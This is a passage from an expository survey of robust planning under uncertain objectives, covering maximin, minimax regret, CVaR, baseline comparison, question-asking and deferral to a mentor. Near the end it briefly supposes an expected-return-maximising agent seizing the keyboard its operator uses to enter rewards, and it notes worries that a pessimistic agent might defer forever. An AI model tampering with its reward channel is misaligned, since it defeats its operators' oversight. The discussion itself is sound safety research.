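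Rescaling a candidate's returns cannot change whether a maximin agent acts. Multiplying the returns by a positive number preserves their signs, so it cannot create or remove a policy whose return is positive under every candidate. When such policies exist, the scales affect which one the agent picks. They can also affect how it divides its effort, since the agent may spend most of it on a candidate whose returns are hard to raise above zero.

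A planner could rescale every candidate objective so that the difference in return between its best and worst policies is the same. The range of returns is 4 under A and B and 2 under C, so rescaling doubles the relative weight of C and lowers the regret-minimising probability to ½. But rescaling treats a trivial preference as if it mattered as much as a serious one.

Some problems have common units. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows people's utility under the current policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, but knows only how they would vote on a new one. Suppose everyone's utility is now 0.4 and 60 per cent of people favour the new policy. Supporters would end up between 0.4 and 1 and opponents between 0 and 0.4, so the new average would be between 0.24 and 0.76.

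Maximin keeps the current policy, and would do so even with 99 per cent support for the change, because the new policy's lower limit would still be only 0.396. Minimax regret adopts the new policy, because changing could lose 0.16 while not changing could lose 0.36. It recommends the change whenever the share of supporters exceeds the current average utility, so 41 per cent support would be enough here. That low threshold depends on the scale, on which people at 0.4 have more to gain than to lose.

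### Averaging over the worst candidates

Both maximin and minimax regret ignore how likely each candidate is. A planner with a probability distribution over the candidates can use a rule that falls between the worst case and the average. Chen and Bowling's *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization* proposes a family of such rules called k-of-N. Each rule draws $N$ candidates from the distribution and averages a policy's returns over the $k$ candidates under which it does worst. The policy's score is the expected value of that average, which equals the ordinary expected return when $k=N$ and approaches the worst case when $k=1$ and $N$ is large.

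If $k/N$ stays fixed while $N$ grows, the score approaches the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average return over the worst fraction $\eta=k/N$ of the distribution. For a list of candidates with probabilities $w_i$ and known transitions, a linear program maximises CVaR exactly:

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{\mu,\,t,\,z}\quad & t-\frac1\eta\sum_i w_i z_i\\ \text{subject to}\quad & z_i\ge t-\mu\cdot r_i,\quad z_i\ge0\quad\text{for every } i,\\ & \mu\ \text{satisfies the flow equations},\quad \mu\ge0.\end{aligned}$$

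Each $z_i$ measures how far the return under candidate $i$ falls short of $t$. This program is only slightly larger than the one for maximin, so the milder rule takes little extra computation.

Let $c$ be the probability of C in the errand example, with A and B equally likely. An agent that averages over the worst fraction $\eta$ of cases does both errands when $\eta$ is greater than $2c$. If C has a probability of 1 per cent, the agent acts when it averages over the worst 5 per cent of cases. If C is as likely as A or B, the agent acts only when it averages over more than two thirds of the distribution. Even the 1-of-2 rule then recommends doing nothing, because a sample of two contains C with probability 5/9.

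For larger problems, Chen and Bowling treat the choice of policy as a game against an adversary who picks the $k$ worst samples. Their algorithm repeatedly draws samples, evaluates the current policy on them and adjusts the policy to do better on the worst ones. When only the rewards are uncertain, it gets close to the best policy in polynomial time.

Maximising a single percentile, such as the return that the policy exceeds with 90 per cent probability, is NP-hard in general. Chen and Bowling prove that a rule is tractable if it never gives a better outcome more weight than a worse one and meets some technical conditions. The expected value, the worst case and CVaR all qualify, but a single percentile does not, because it gives no weight to outcomes below it.

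The method was tested on a simplified diabetes problem with nine states and uncertain rewards and transitions. The 1-of-5 and 10-of-50 rules have the same ratio but produced different policies. The 10-of-50 policy did worse in favourable cases but slightly better in the worst fifth.

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) use k-of-N planning to make agents careful in unfamiliar situations. They train 2,000 neural networks to predict rewards in a familiar environment and treat the networks as samples from a distribution over reward functions. The networks' predictions are similar on familiar inputs but may differ on new ones.

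In one experiment, the agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses a label, earning 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, or takes a "help" action that always earns 0.25. After training, it sees pictures of clothing or letters, for which it has never received any reward. In the 2021 version of the paper, Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain that all the networks learn to predict the same value for help, even for new pictures, because its reward never varied. The networks disagree about the labels, so a rule that emphasises bad cases favours help.

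Under 1-of-20, the most cautious rule tested, the agent asked for help on 29 per cent of clothing pictures when it planned for all the pictures together. When it planned for each picture separately, it asked for help on 89 per cent of clothing pictures and 68 per cent of letters. Separate planning lets the worst reward function change from picture to picture, much as it changes from state to state on a rectangular hull. On familiar digits, the same agent asked for help less than 2 per cent of the time, and every agent labelled at least 96.9 per cent of them correctly.

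The agents also found less obvious forms of caution. When labels with higher numbers brought larger rewards and larger penalties, the cautious agents chose lower numbers for pictures of clothing. In a driving task, obstacles appeared only beside the road during training, but also on the road during the test. Agents that ignored uncertainty almost always drove at full speed, while the cautious ones drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles.

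This caution depends on what the networks have learned and on the size of the reward for help. With 1 per cent of the training images and some noise in the rewards, the networks had not learned that help was reliable, and a more pessimistic rule did not make the agent ask more often. The cautious agents asked for help with almost every unfamiliar picture when help earned a reward of 0.5, but less often when it earned 0.1.

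Mohammedalamen and colleagues assign no true rewards to the unfamiliar situations, so they can describe how the agents behave there but cannot measure how much reward the agents lose through caution or determine whether they were too cautious. Their implementation also requires known transitions and a state space small enough to evaluate each policy exactly.

An earlier method, from *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020), does weigh gains against losses. It learns a distribution over rewards from demonstrations and maximises a weighted sum of expected return and CVaR. The paper reports better overall performance than either a maximin method or one that ignores risk.

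Someone still has to choose how pessimistic each of these rules should be. The forum post *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?* argues that there is no principled way to choose, because a level of pessimism that works well in one possible world may be disastrous in another, and the designer may not know which world is real. Averaging over the candidate objectives instead is also risky. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that if one reward model in an ensemble scores bad behaviour too highly, averaging does not stop a policy from exploiting the error.

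### Removing candidates from the set

A planner can also drop candidates that seem too unlikely. Without C, the maximin agent goes back to doing both errands. Dropping a candidate is easy because it only shortens the list. The planning problem gets harder if the planner may ignore a different few candidates for each policy, since that amounts to maximising a percentile.

Trimming ignores how bad the discarded candidates are. Suppose C has a probability of 1 per cent and the planner drops every candidate below 2 per cent. The agent does both errands whether each is worth −1 or −1,000 under C. CVaR takes this severity into account. If we multiply C's values by $m$, the condition for doing both errands becomes $\eta>(m+1)c$. An agent that averages over the worst 10 per cent of cases does both while $m$ is below 9 and does nothing once $m$ exceeds 9.

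The result of trimming can also change abruptly. If the probability of C rises from 1.9 to 2.1 per cent, the agent goes from running two errands to running none. Trimming is easier to defend when the evidence rules a candidate out, or when the candidate appeared only because someone replaced a coupled set with its hull.

### Comparing with a baseline policy

In many settings there is already a policy in use, and the planner can look for the largest improvement on it that holds under every candidate. If the baseline has state-action frequencies $\mu_B$, the planner solves

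$$\max_{\mu}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;(\mu-\mu_B)\cdot r$$

This is maximin with the baseline as the reference point. When the transitions are known and the candidate rewards are given as a list, the problem is still a linear program, and its solution is at least as good as the baseline under every candidate.

The rule replaces a preference for inaction with a preference for the baseline. With candidates A, B and C, an agent whose baseline is to do nothing will do nothing. If its baseline is errand 1 alone, it will keep doing only errand 1, because any change lowers its return under A. If it already does both errands, it will keep doing both. Skipping an errand would help under C, but the average of A and B makes each errand worth +1, so skipping either one lowers the return under A or B. As in the test from the start of this section, the agent keeps its baseline whenever the baseline is optimal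 under some average of the candidates. The rule therefore prevents timidity when the baseline is good, but it can also keep the agent from improving on a poor baseline.

When a guaranteed improvement exists, the planner has to compare an alternative policy with the baseline under the same candidate to find it. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, the baseline earns 0 at the first step and then enters a state worth either +10 or −10, depending on unknown transitions. An alternative earns 1 at the first step and enters the same state. A common safety test accepts the alternative only if its worst return exceeds the baseline's best. The test rejects it because −9 does not exceed +10, even though the alternative earns exactly 1 more than the baseline in both cases.

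As with ordinary maximin, the best improvement may require randomisation. Because the exact problem is NP-hard when transitions are uncertain, Petrik and colleagues tested an approximation that treats the baseline's own transitions as known. In a grid task modelled on customers using a website, the approximation improved on the baseline even with little data, whereas optimising the estimated model directly could do much worse than the baseline. The approximation kept the baseline's actions in poorly understood states and changed them elsewhere. It also gave the best results in most cases in a task that involved buying and selling energy with a battery.

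The baseline can also be a human demonstrator. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) compares the agent's return with the demonstrator's under each reward function. If the agent encounters a feature as often as the demonstrator did, uncertainty about that feature adds no risk. The agent is cautious about departing from the demonstrated behavior, because visiting places the demonstrator avoided adds risk.

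A softer version penalises losses without demanding that there be none. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give an agent its own task together with a distribution over value functions $V$, which represent how well others can do from each state. When the agent finishes in state $s'$, it receives an additional reward proportional to

$$\sum_V P(V)\,\min\{V(s'),\,V(s_0)\}$$

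where $s_0$ is the starting state. Leaving others worse off than at the start lowers this reward, but leaving them better off does not raise it.

Under this rule with a uniform prior, doing both errands causes an average penalized loss of ⅔, all from C. If each errand is worth +1 under the agent's own task, the agent does both as long as the weight on others' losses is less than three times the weight on its task. The rule therefore permits some harm if the reward is large enough, and the designer has to choose how much reward justifies a given harm.

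### When inaction is the right choice

If C is plausible and the harm it describes is unacceptable, the maximin agent is right to leave both errands alone. The case for inaction is strongest when the harm is irreversible, because an agent that waits can usually run the errands later, after someone has found out whether C is true.

When the stakes are high enough, the three rules largely agree. Suppose doing both errands under C causes a permanent loss of 1,000. An agent that maximises expected value does nothing once the probability of C exceeds about 0.2 per cent. A minimax-regret agent does each errand with a probability of about 0.3 per cent. A planner who cannot tolerate even that risk has a reason to prefer maximin, which avoids it completely.

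This argument assumes that inaction is safe. Setting its value to zero under every candidate makes the candidates comparable, but it does not make inaction harmless. A value of +3 for errand 1 may mean that the errand brings a gain of 3 or prevents a loss of 3, and the calculation is the same either way. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives the example of a doctor choosing between monitoring and aggressive treatment for a patient at risk of illness. Monitoring avoids the side effects of treatment but may allow the illness to develop.

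Sometimes the agent cannot tell which choice is the cautious one. The post on partial maximisers describes an AI that finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons. If the button launches them, the AI should leave it alone, but if the button cancels a launch already under way, leaving it alone is catastrophic.

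## Learning, asking and deferring during execution

The policies in the previous sections use only what the planner knows before the agent starts. The agent may learn more about the true objective later, and a plan that allows for this can sometimes guarantee a better result. How much better depends on who provides the information, when it arrives and what the agent has to do to get it.

### When the agent sees its rewards

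In Grand-Clément's one-state example, one candidate rewards only the first action and the other rewards only the second. An agent that never sees its rewards does best by tossing a fair coin in every period, which guarantees $1/(2(1-\gamma))$. If the agent does see its rewards, Grand-Clément points out, it needs to toss the coin only once. A reward of 1 means it has found the right action, and a reward of 0 means the other action is right. From then on it earns 1 in every period, so its guarantee is

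$$\frac12+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, the guarantee rises from 5 to 9.5, compared with 10 for an agent that knew the objective from the start. No policy can guarantee more than 9.5, because any first choice earns one half on average if the two candidates are equally likely.

The gain disappears if every weighted average of the two rewards is also a candidate. Under one of these averages, both actions earn ½ per period, so no policy can guarantee more than 5. Grand-Clément proves that there is likewise no gain for any compact convex set of rewards. Maximin equals minimax on such a set, so the set contains a candidate under which even an agent that knew the objective could earn no more than the maximin value.

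Adding the averages made no difference when the agent could not see its rewards, because the return of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards. A policy that reacts to rewards behaves differently under different candidates, so its return is no longer linear.

Learning can still be worthwhile on the larger set, even though it does not improve the worst case. Suppose the true candidate gives a reward of $p$ for the first action and $1-p$ for the second, and let $\gamma=0.9$. An agent that chooses its first action by a coin toss, works out $p$ from the reward and then keeps to the better action has an expected discounted reward of $0.5+9\max\{p,1-p\}$, which is between 5 and 9.5. An agent that tosses a coin in every period gets 5 for every $p$. The two policies are equal under maximin because both have a worst case of 5. Under minimax regret, learning is better because its largest regret is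 0.5, compared with 5 for tossing a coin in every period.

Learning by acting also fails when a maximin agent's first experiment could leave it worse off than doing nothing. In the errand example with candidates A, B and C, the agent can find out whether C is true only by running an errand, which loses 1 if C is true. Doing nothing is therefore still the only maximin policy, even if the agent would see its rewards, so if C is false, the agent never finds out. It can avoid this by asking someone before it acts.

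### Asking about the reward function

Regan and Boutilier developed their minimax-regret method mainly to decide what to ask. The planner knows the transitions and has upper and lower bounds on the reward for each state-action pair. It computes the minimax-regret policy, asks a question, removes the reward functions that the answer rules out, and repeats until the largest regret is acceptably low.

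Each question has the form "Is $r(s,a)$ at least $b$?", where $b$ is the midpoint of the current interval, so either answer halves the interval. Regan and Boutilier note that the planner can avoid asking about numbers by rephrasing the question as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble.

They compare two rules for choosing the state-action pair. "Halve largest gap" picks the pair with the widest interval. "Current solution" multiplies each interval's width by the pair's state-action frequency under the minimax-regret policy or the rival policy that causes its largest regret, whichever visits the pair more. It then picks the pair with the highest product. If neither policy ever collects a reward, narrowing that reward's interval does not change the regret between them.

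The errand example shows why the planner can stop asking questions before it knows the exact rewards. Suppose the candidates are A, B and all their averages, so the errands' values satisfy $u_1+u_2=2$ and $u_1$ lies between −1 and 3. The minimax regret is 1. The planner asks whether $u_1$ is at least 1. If so, $u_2$ is at most 1, and the minimax regret falls to ½, which the agent achieves by doing errand 1 and tossing a coin to decide whether to do errand 2. The planner then asks whether $u_1$ is at least 2. If it is, errand 2 has zero or negative value, and the agent should do only errand 1. If it isn't, both errands have positive value and the agent should do both. Two questions are also enough if the first answer is no. In either case, the planner ends up with a zero-regret policy, although $u_1$ could still be anywhere in an interval of length 1. Coupling helps because each answer about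 errand 1 also narrows the range of possible values for errand 2.

The intervals in the experiments were independent, so each answer gave information about only one reward. On 20 random MDPs, each with ten states, five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards, the current-solution rule reduced the minimax regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average. It found a near-optimal policy in fewer than 50, and the remaining questions served to prove that the policy was good. At the end, the intervals still had 67.8 per cent of their original total width. Halving the largest gap cut the total width to 15.6 per cent but lowered regret more slowly. The current-solution rule led to no questions about most rewards and up to eight about a few, which is enough to shrink an interval to 1/256 of its original width.

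In the two-server task, which has 900 state-action pairs, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. These questions covered only 12 per cent of the pairs. The questions covered 68 per cent when the planner used the maximin policy to choose them. In the random MDPs, after the first few questions, the minimax-regret planner had a better worst-case return than the planners that maximised worst-case return, because its questions removed more of the uncertainty that mattered.

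The method assumes that someone can answer questions about any state and action, including ones the agent has never encountered, and that every answer is correct. A single wrong answer can remove the true objective from the candidate set, in which case the computed bound on regret no longer holds. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work. They also acknowledge that their questions don't prevent people from confusing immediate reward with long-term value.

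This strategy requires solving a new minimax-regret problem after each answer, though these problems generally get faster to solve as the set shrinks. In the server task, the planner used the faster approximation, which can underestimate regret, so it might stop asking too early. Halving the largest gap takes less computation, because the planner needs to compute regret only to decide when to stop, and can do that every few questions.

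### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that can hand any decision to a mentor, such as a human. The agent considers a countable set of world-models, each of which predicts the next observation and reward from the entire history of actions, observations and rewards. Each world-model therefore combines a hypothesis about the objective with one about how the world works. Cohen and Hutter do not assume known transitions or a finite set of states.

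The agent starts with a prior over world-models and another over models of the mentor, and updates both by Bayes' rule. At each step it does the following:

1. It collects the most probable world-models until their total probability exceeds $\beta$, for example 95 per cent.
2. It finds the policy with the highest expected return under the worst of these models. This return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is $Y$.
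3. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random from its current beliefs, and computes the return $X$ that this mentor would get in this world.
4. It defers to the mentor if $X$ exceeds $Y$ by more than a random positive amount, or if $Y=0$. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

If the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, an agent with $X=0.8$ and $Y=0.4$ has a 20 per cent chance of deferring. The agent evaluates the whole future of each plan under one worst-case model, so it does not combine the worst parts of several models, whereas planning on a rectangular hull does. But it replans at every step, and the worst-case model may change as the agent's beliefs change.

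The mentor explores on the agent's behalf. In a repeated version of the errand task, an agent that takes C seriously would not run an errand itself, but it might see the mentor run errands and earn good rewards. C would then become less probable and eventually drop out of the set the agent plans against.

Cohen and Hutter prove that if the agent's priors include the true world-model and the mentor's true policy, then with probability 1, any shortfall in its expected return relative to the mentor's approaches zero. The probability of deferring also approaches zero with probability 1, but the theorem does not give a time after which the agent never defers again. The agent can do better than the mentor. In one example, heads earns 1, tails earns ½, and the mentor chooses between them with a fair coin toss. The agent learns to pick heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

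Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let $E$ be such an event, and consider a world-model that matches the true one until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as $E$ has not happened, the two models make identical predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent keeps this gloomy variant in its set, and any plan that causes $E$ immediately has a worst-case return of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or defers. The probability that it never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

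$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w_E},$$

where $w_E$ is the prior probability of the gloomy variant. The designers do not have to describe $E$ or know that it is bad. They need only choose a set of world-models rich enough to include the variant, which requires a bound on how hard it is to compute whether $E$ has happened.

The bound can require extreme pessimism. If $w_E$ is one in 100,000, $\beta$ must be at least 0.9999999 to keep the risk below 1 per cent. A long initial period in which the mentor makes all the decisions would help, because it raises the probability of the true model and its variants before the agent begins to act.

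Cohen posted about the design on the AI Alignment Forum (michaelcohen 2020), also under the title *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. He wrote that it was unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that made people confident it was safe. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting and is less likely to do better than the mentor. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, worried that such an agent might always defer and so be useless. The theorem rules this out in the limit for any fixed $\beta$ below 1, but it doesn't bound how long the agent might take to become independent, so Shah's worry still stands in practice.

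Another argument for the pessimistic agent concerns hypotheses about its reward. Suppose a human operator enters the rewards on a keyboard. Two world-models may fit the data equally well. In one, the reward depends on the operator's satisfaction, and in the other, it depends on which keys someone presses. An agent that maximises expected return might take over the keyboard, or experiment to find out which model is true. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models expects little reward from taking over the keyboard, because doing so would displease the operator. Cohen thinks this requires a much lower $\beta$ than the safety theorem does. The argument is informal, and Cohen and Hutter do not claim to have settled the matter.

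The agent needs a lot of feedback, with a reward at every step and a mentor available whenever it defers. The safety theorem does not restrict what the mentor does, so people must trust the mentor not to cause the catastrophe. Computation is an even bigger obstacle. Cohen and Hutter say that the agent is tractable only with a very simple set of world-models, so it is mainly an ideal to approximate. As one approximation, Cohen suggests an adversary that searches for a simple world-model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad. This search could miss the model that matters, and nobody has shown that the safety theorem would still hold with this approximation.

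### Preparing several policies in advance

Sometimes the planner will learn the true model, but too late to design a new policy. A rescue team may see which roads are blocked only when it arrives, and a hospital may need to validate a treatment protocol long before it meets the patient. The planner that Lutz and colleagues study therefore prepares policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$ for a finite list of MDPs and picks one when it learns which MDP is true. It chooses them to minimise

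$$\max_{M}\;\min_{i}\;\big[V^*(M)-V(M,\pi_i)\big],$$

where $V^*(M)$ is the best return in MDP $M$ and $V(M,\pi_i)$ is the return of policy $i$.

In the errand example with A, B and C, the best single deterministic policy is to do both errands, and its largest regret is 2. If the planner prepares two policies, doing both errands and doing nothing, the largest regret falls to 1. With three policies (errand 1 alone, errand 2 alone and doing nothing), it falls to zero, and the agent does nothing only if C turns out to be true.

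When the transitions are known, minimising the regret of a single randomised policy is easy, but preparing several policies can still be hard. The proof uses set cover, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some $k$ sets from a given collection together contain every item. The corresponding MDP has one state, one action per set and one candidate reward function per item. An action earns 1 under a candidate if its set contains that candidate's item, and 0 otherwise. A policy therefore has zero regret under a candidate only if the set for every action it might take contains the item. This means that $k$ policies can include a zero-regret policy for every candidate exactly when $k$ sets cover all the items, whether or not the policies may randomise.

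Lutz and colleagues designed KAPS, an exact algorithm for this problem. Its outer search divides the MDPs into $k$ groups, and its inner search finds the best policy for each group. When $k=1$, it needs only the inner search. Adding an MDP to a group can never lower the group's minimax regret, so if two MDPs conflict badly, the outer search can discard every division that puts them together. Lutz and colleagues rule out policies with memory because a single one could identify the true transition model and then act accordingly, which would defeat the purpose of limiting $k$.

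In the experiments, moving from one policy to two reduced regret the most. It eliminated regret in the power-management and frozen-lake problems, and further policies brought smaller gains. The maintenance problem, where only costs vary, is the closest to planning with uncertain objectives. With $k=2$, KAPS took about 100 seconds or less to find provably optimal pairs of policies for maintenance problems with up to 501 states, and for others with up to 100 candidate cost functions. These times are encouraging, but the number of possible divisions grows exponentially with the number of MDPs.

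The feedback assumption is strong because it requires someone to identify the true MDP exactly before the agent acts, and that MDP must be on the list. For an agent that is unsure what people want, this means its designers will determine the true objective just before deployment. If they could do that early enough, the agent could plan for that objective.

Engelen and colleagues drop the assumption that someone reveals the model. Their agent prepares a portfolio of policies and learns which one works best by trying them. The agent knows the rewards but is uncertain about the transitions. In their example, an actuator (a device that moves part of a machine) has an unknown slip level $p$ between 0 and 1. The agent chooses a calibration $c$ from $0,\tfrac18,\tfrac14,\dots,1$, and the action succeeds with probability $1-(p-c)^2$. Regret is the loss compared with using the calibration closest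 to $p$.

| Prepared calibrations | Worst slip level | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0 or 1 | 1/4 |
| 0, ½, 1 | ¼ or ¾ | 1/16 |
| 0, ¼, ½, ¾, 1 | ⅛, ⅜, ⅝ or ⅞ | 1/64 |

Halving the distance between neighbouring calibrations halves the largest error and, because regret is proportional to the square of the error, cuts regret to a quarter. Engelen and colleagues stress that this calculation assumes the agent always uses the best member of its portfolio, so it leaves out any loss incurred in finding that member.

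Finding the best portfolio is intractable in general, so the paper uses a quick approximation. This method divides the range of two unknown parameters into 100 cells, computes the optimal policy at the centre of each cell, and estimates every policy's regret in every cell. It groups policies with similar regrets and keeps one from each group. The paper tests portfolios on controlling a drone in wind and cooling a data centre. The table gives the largest regret over 1,000 randomly drawn parameter values, averaged over three runs. The highest possible return is 100 in the drone task and 2,080 in the data-centre one.

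| Policies in portfolio | Large drone task (1,813 states) | Data centre (330 states) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.126 | 14.28 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 3.86 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 2.82 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 2.79 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.80 |

As in the experiments by Lutz and colleagues, adding a second policy brought the largest improvement. The comparison may overstate this improvement, because the method does not choose its single policy to minimise regret. In the smallest drone task, that policy had a regret of 0.053, while a direct search of the same 100 policies found one with an estimated largest regret of 0.039. The regret figures can also be too low, since 1,000 draws may miss the worst parameter values.

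Building the portfolios took between 44 seconds and 46 minutes, depending on the task. During deployment the agent uses a standard trial-and-error method, UCB, which favours policies that have done well or that it has rarely tried. Each trial lasts 100 steps. After 10,000 trials with a portfolio of ten policies for the data centre, the agent had identified the best one in only about half the runs, though the policy it recommended was nearly as good. A larger portfolio lowers the regret of its best policy but takes longer to search.

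Trial and error of this kind requires an environment that stays the same and lets the agent start again. Every trial has real consequences, so the agent could not safely learn this way if a trial could cause irreversible harm. The agent also needs to see the return from each trial. That is reasonable when the objective is known, as in the experiments by Engelen and colleagues, but an agent with several candidate objectives would need someone to score its trials. Scoring 10,000 trials could require far more human effort than answering the 200 yes-or-no questions in the server task.
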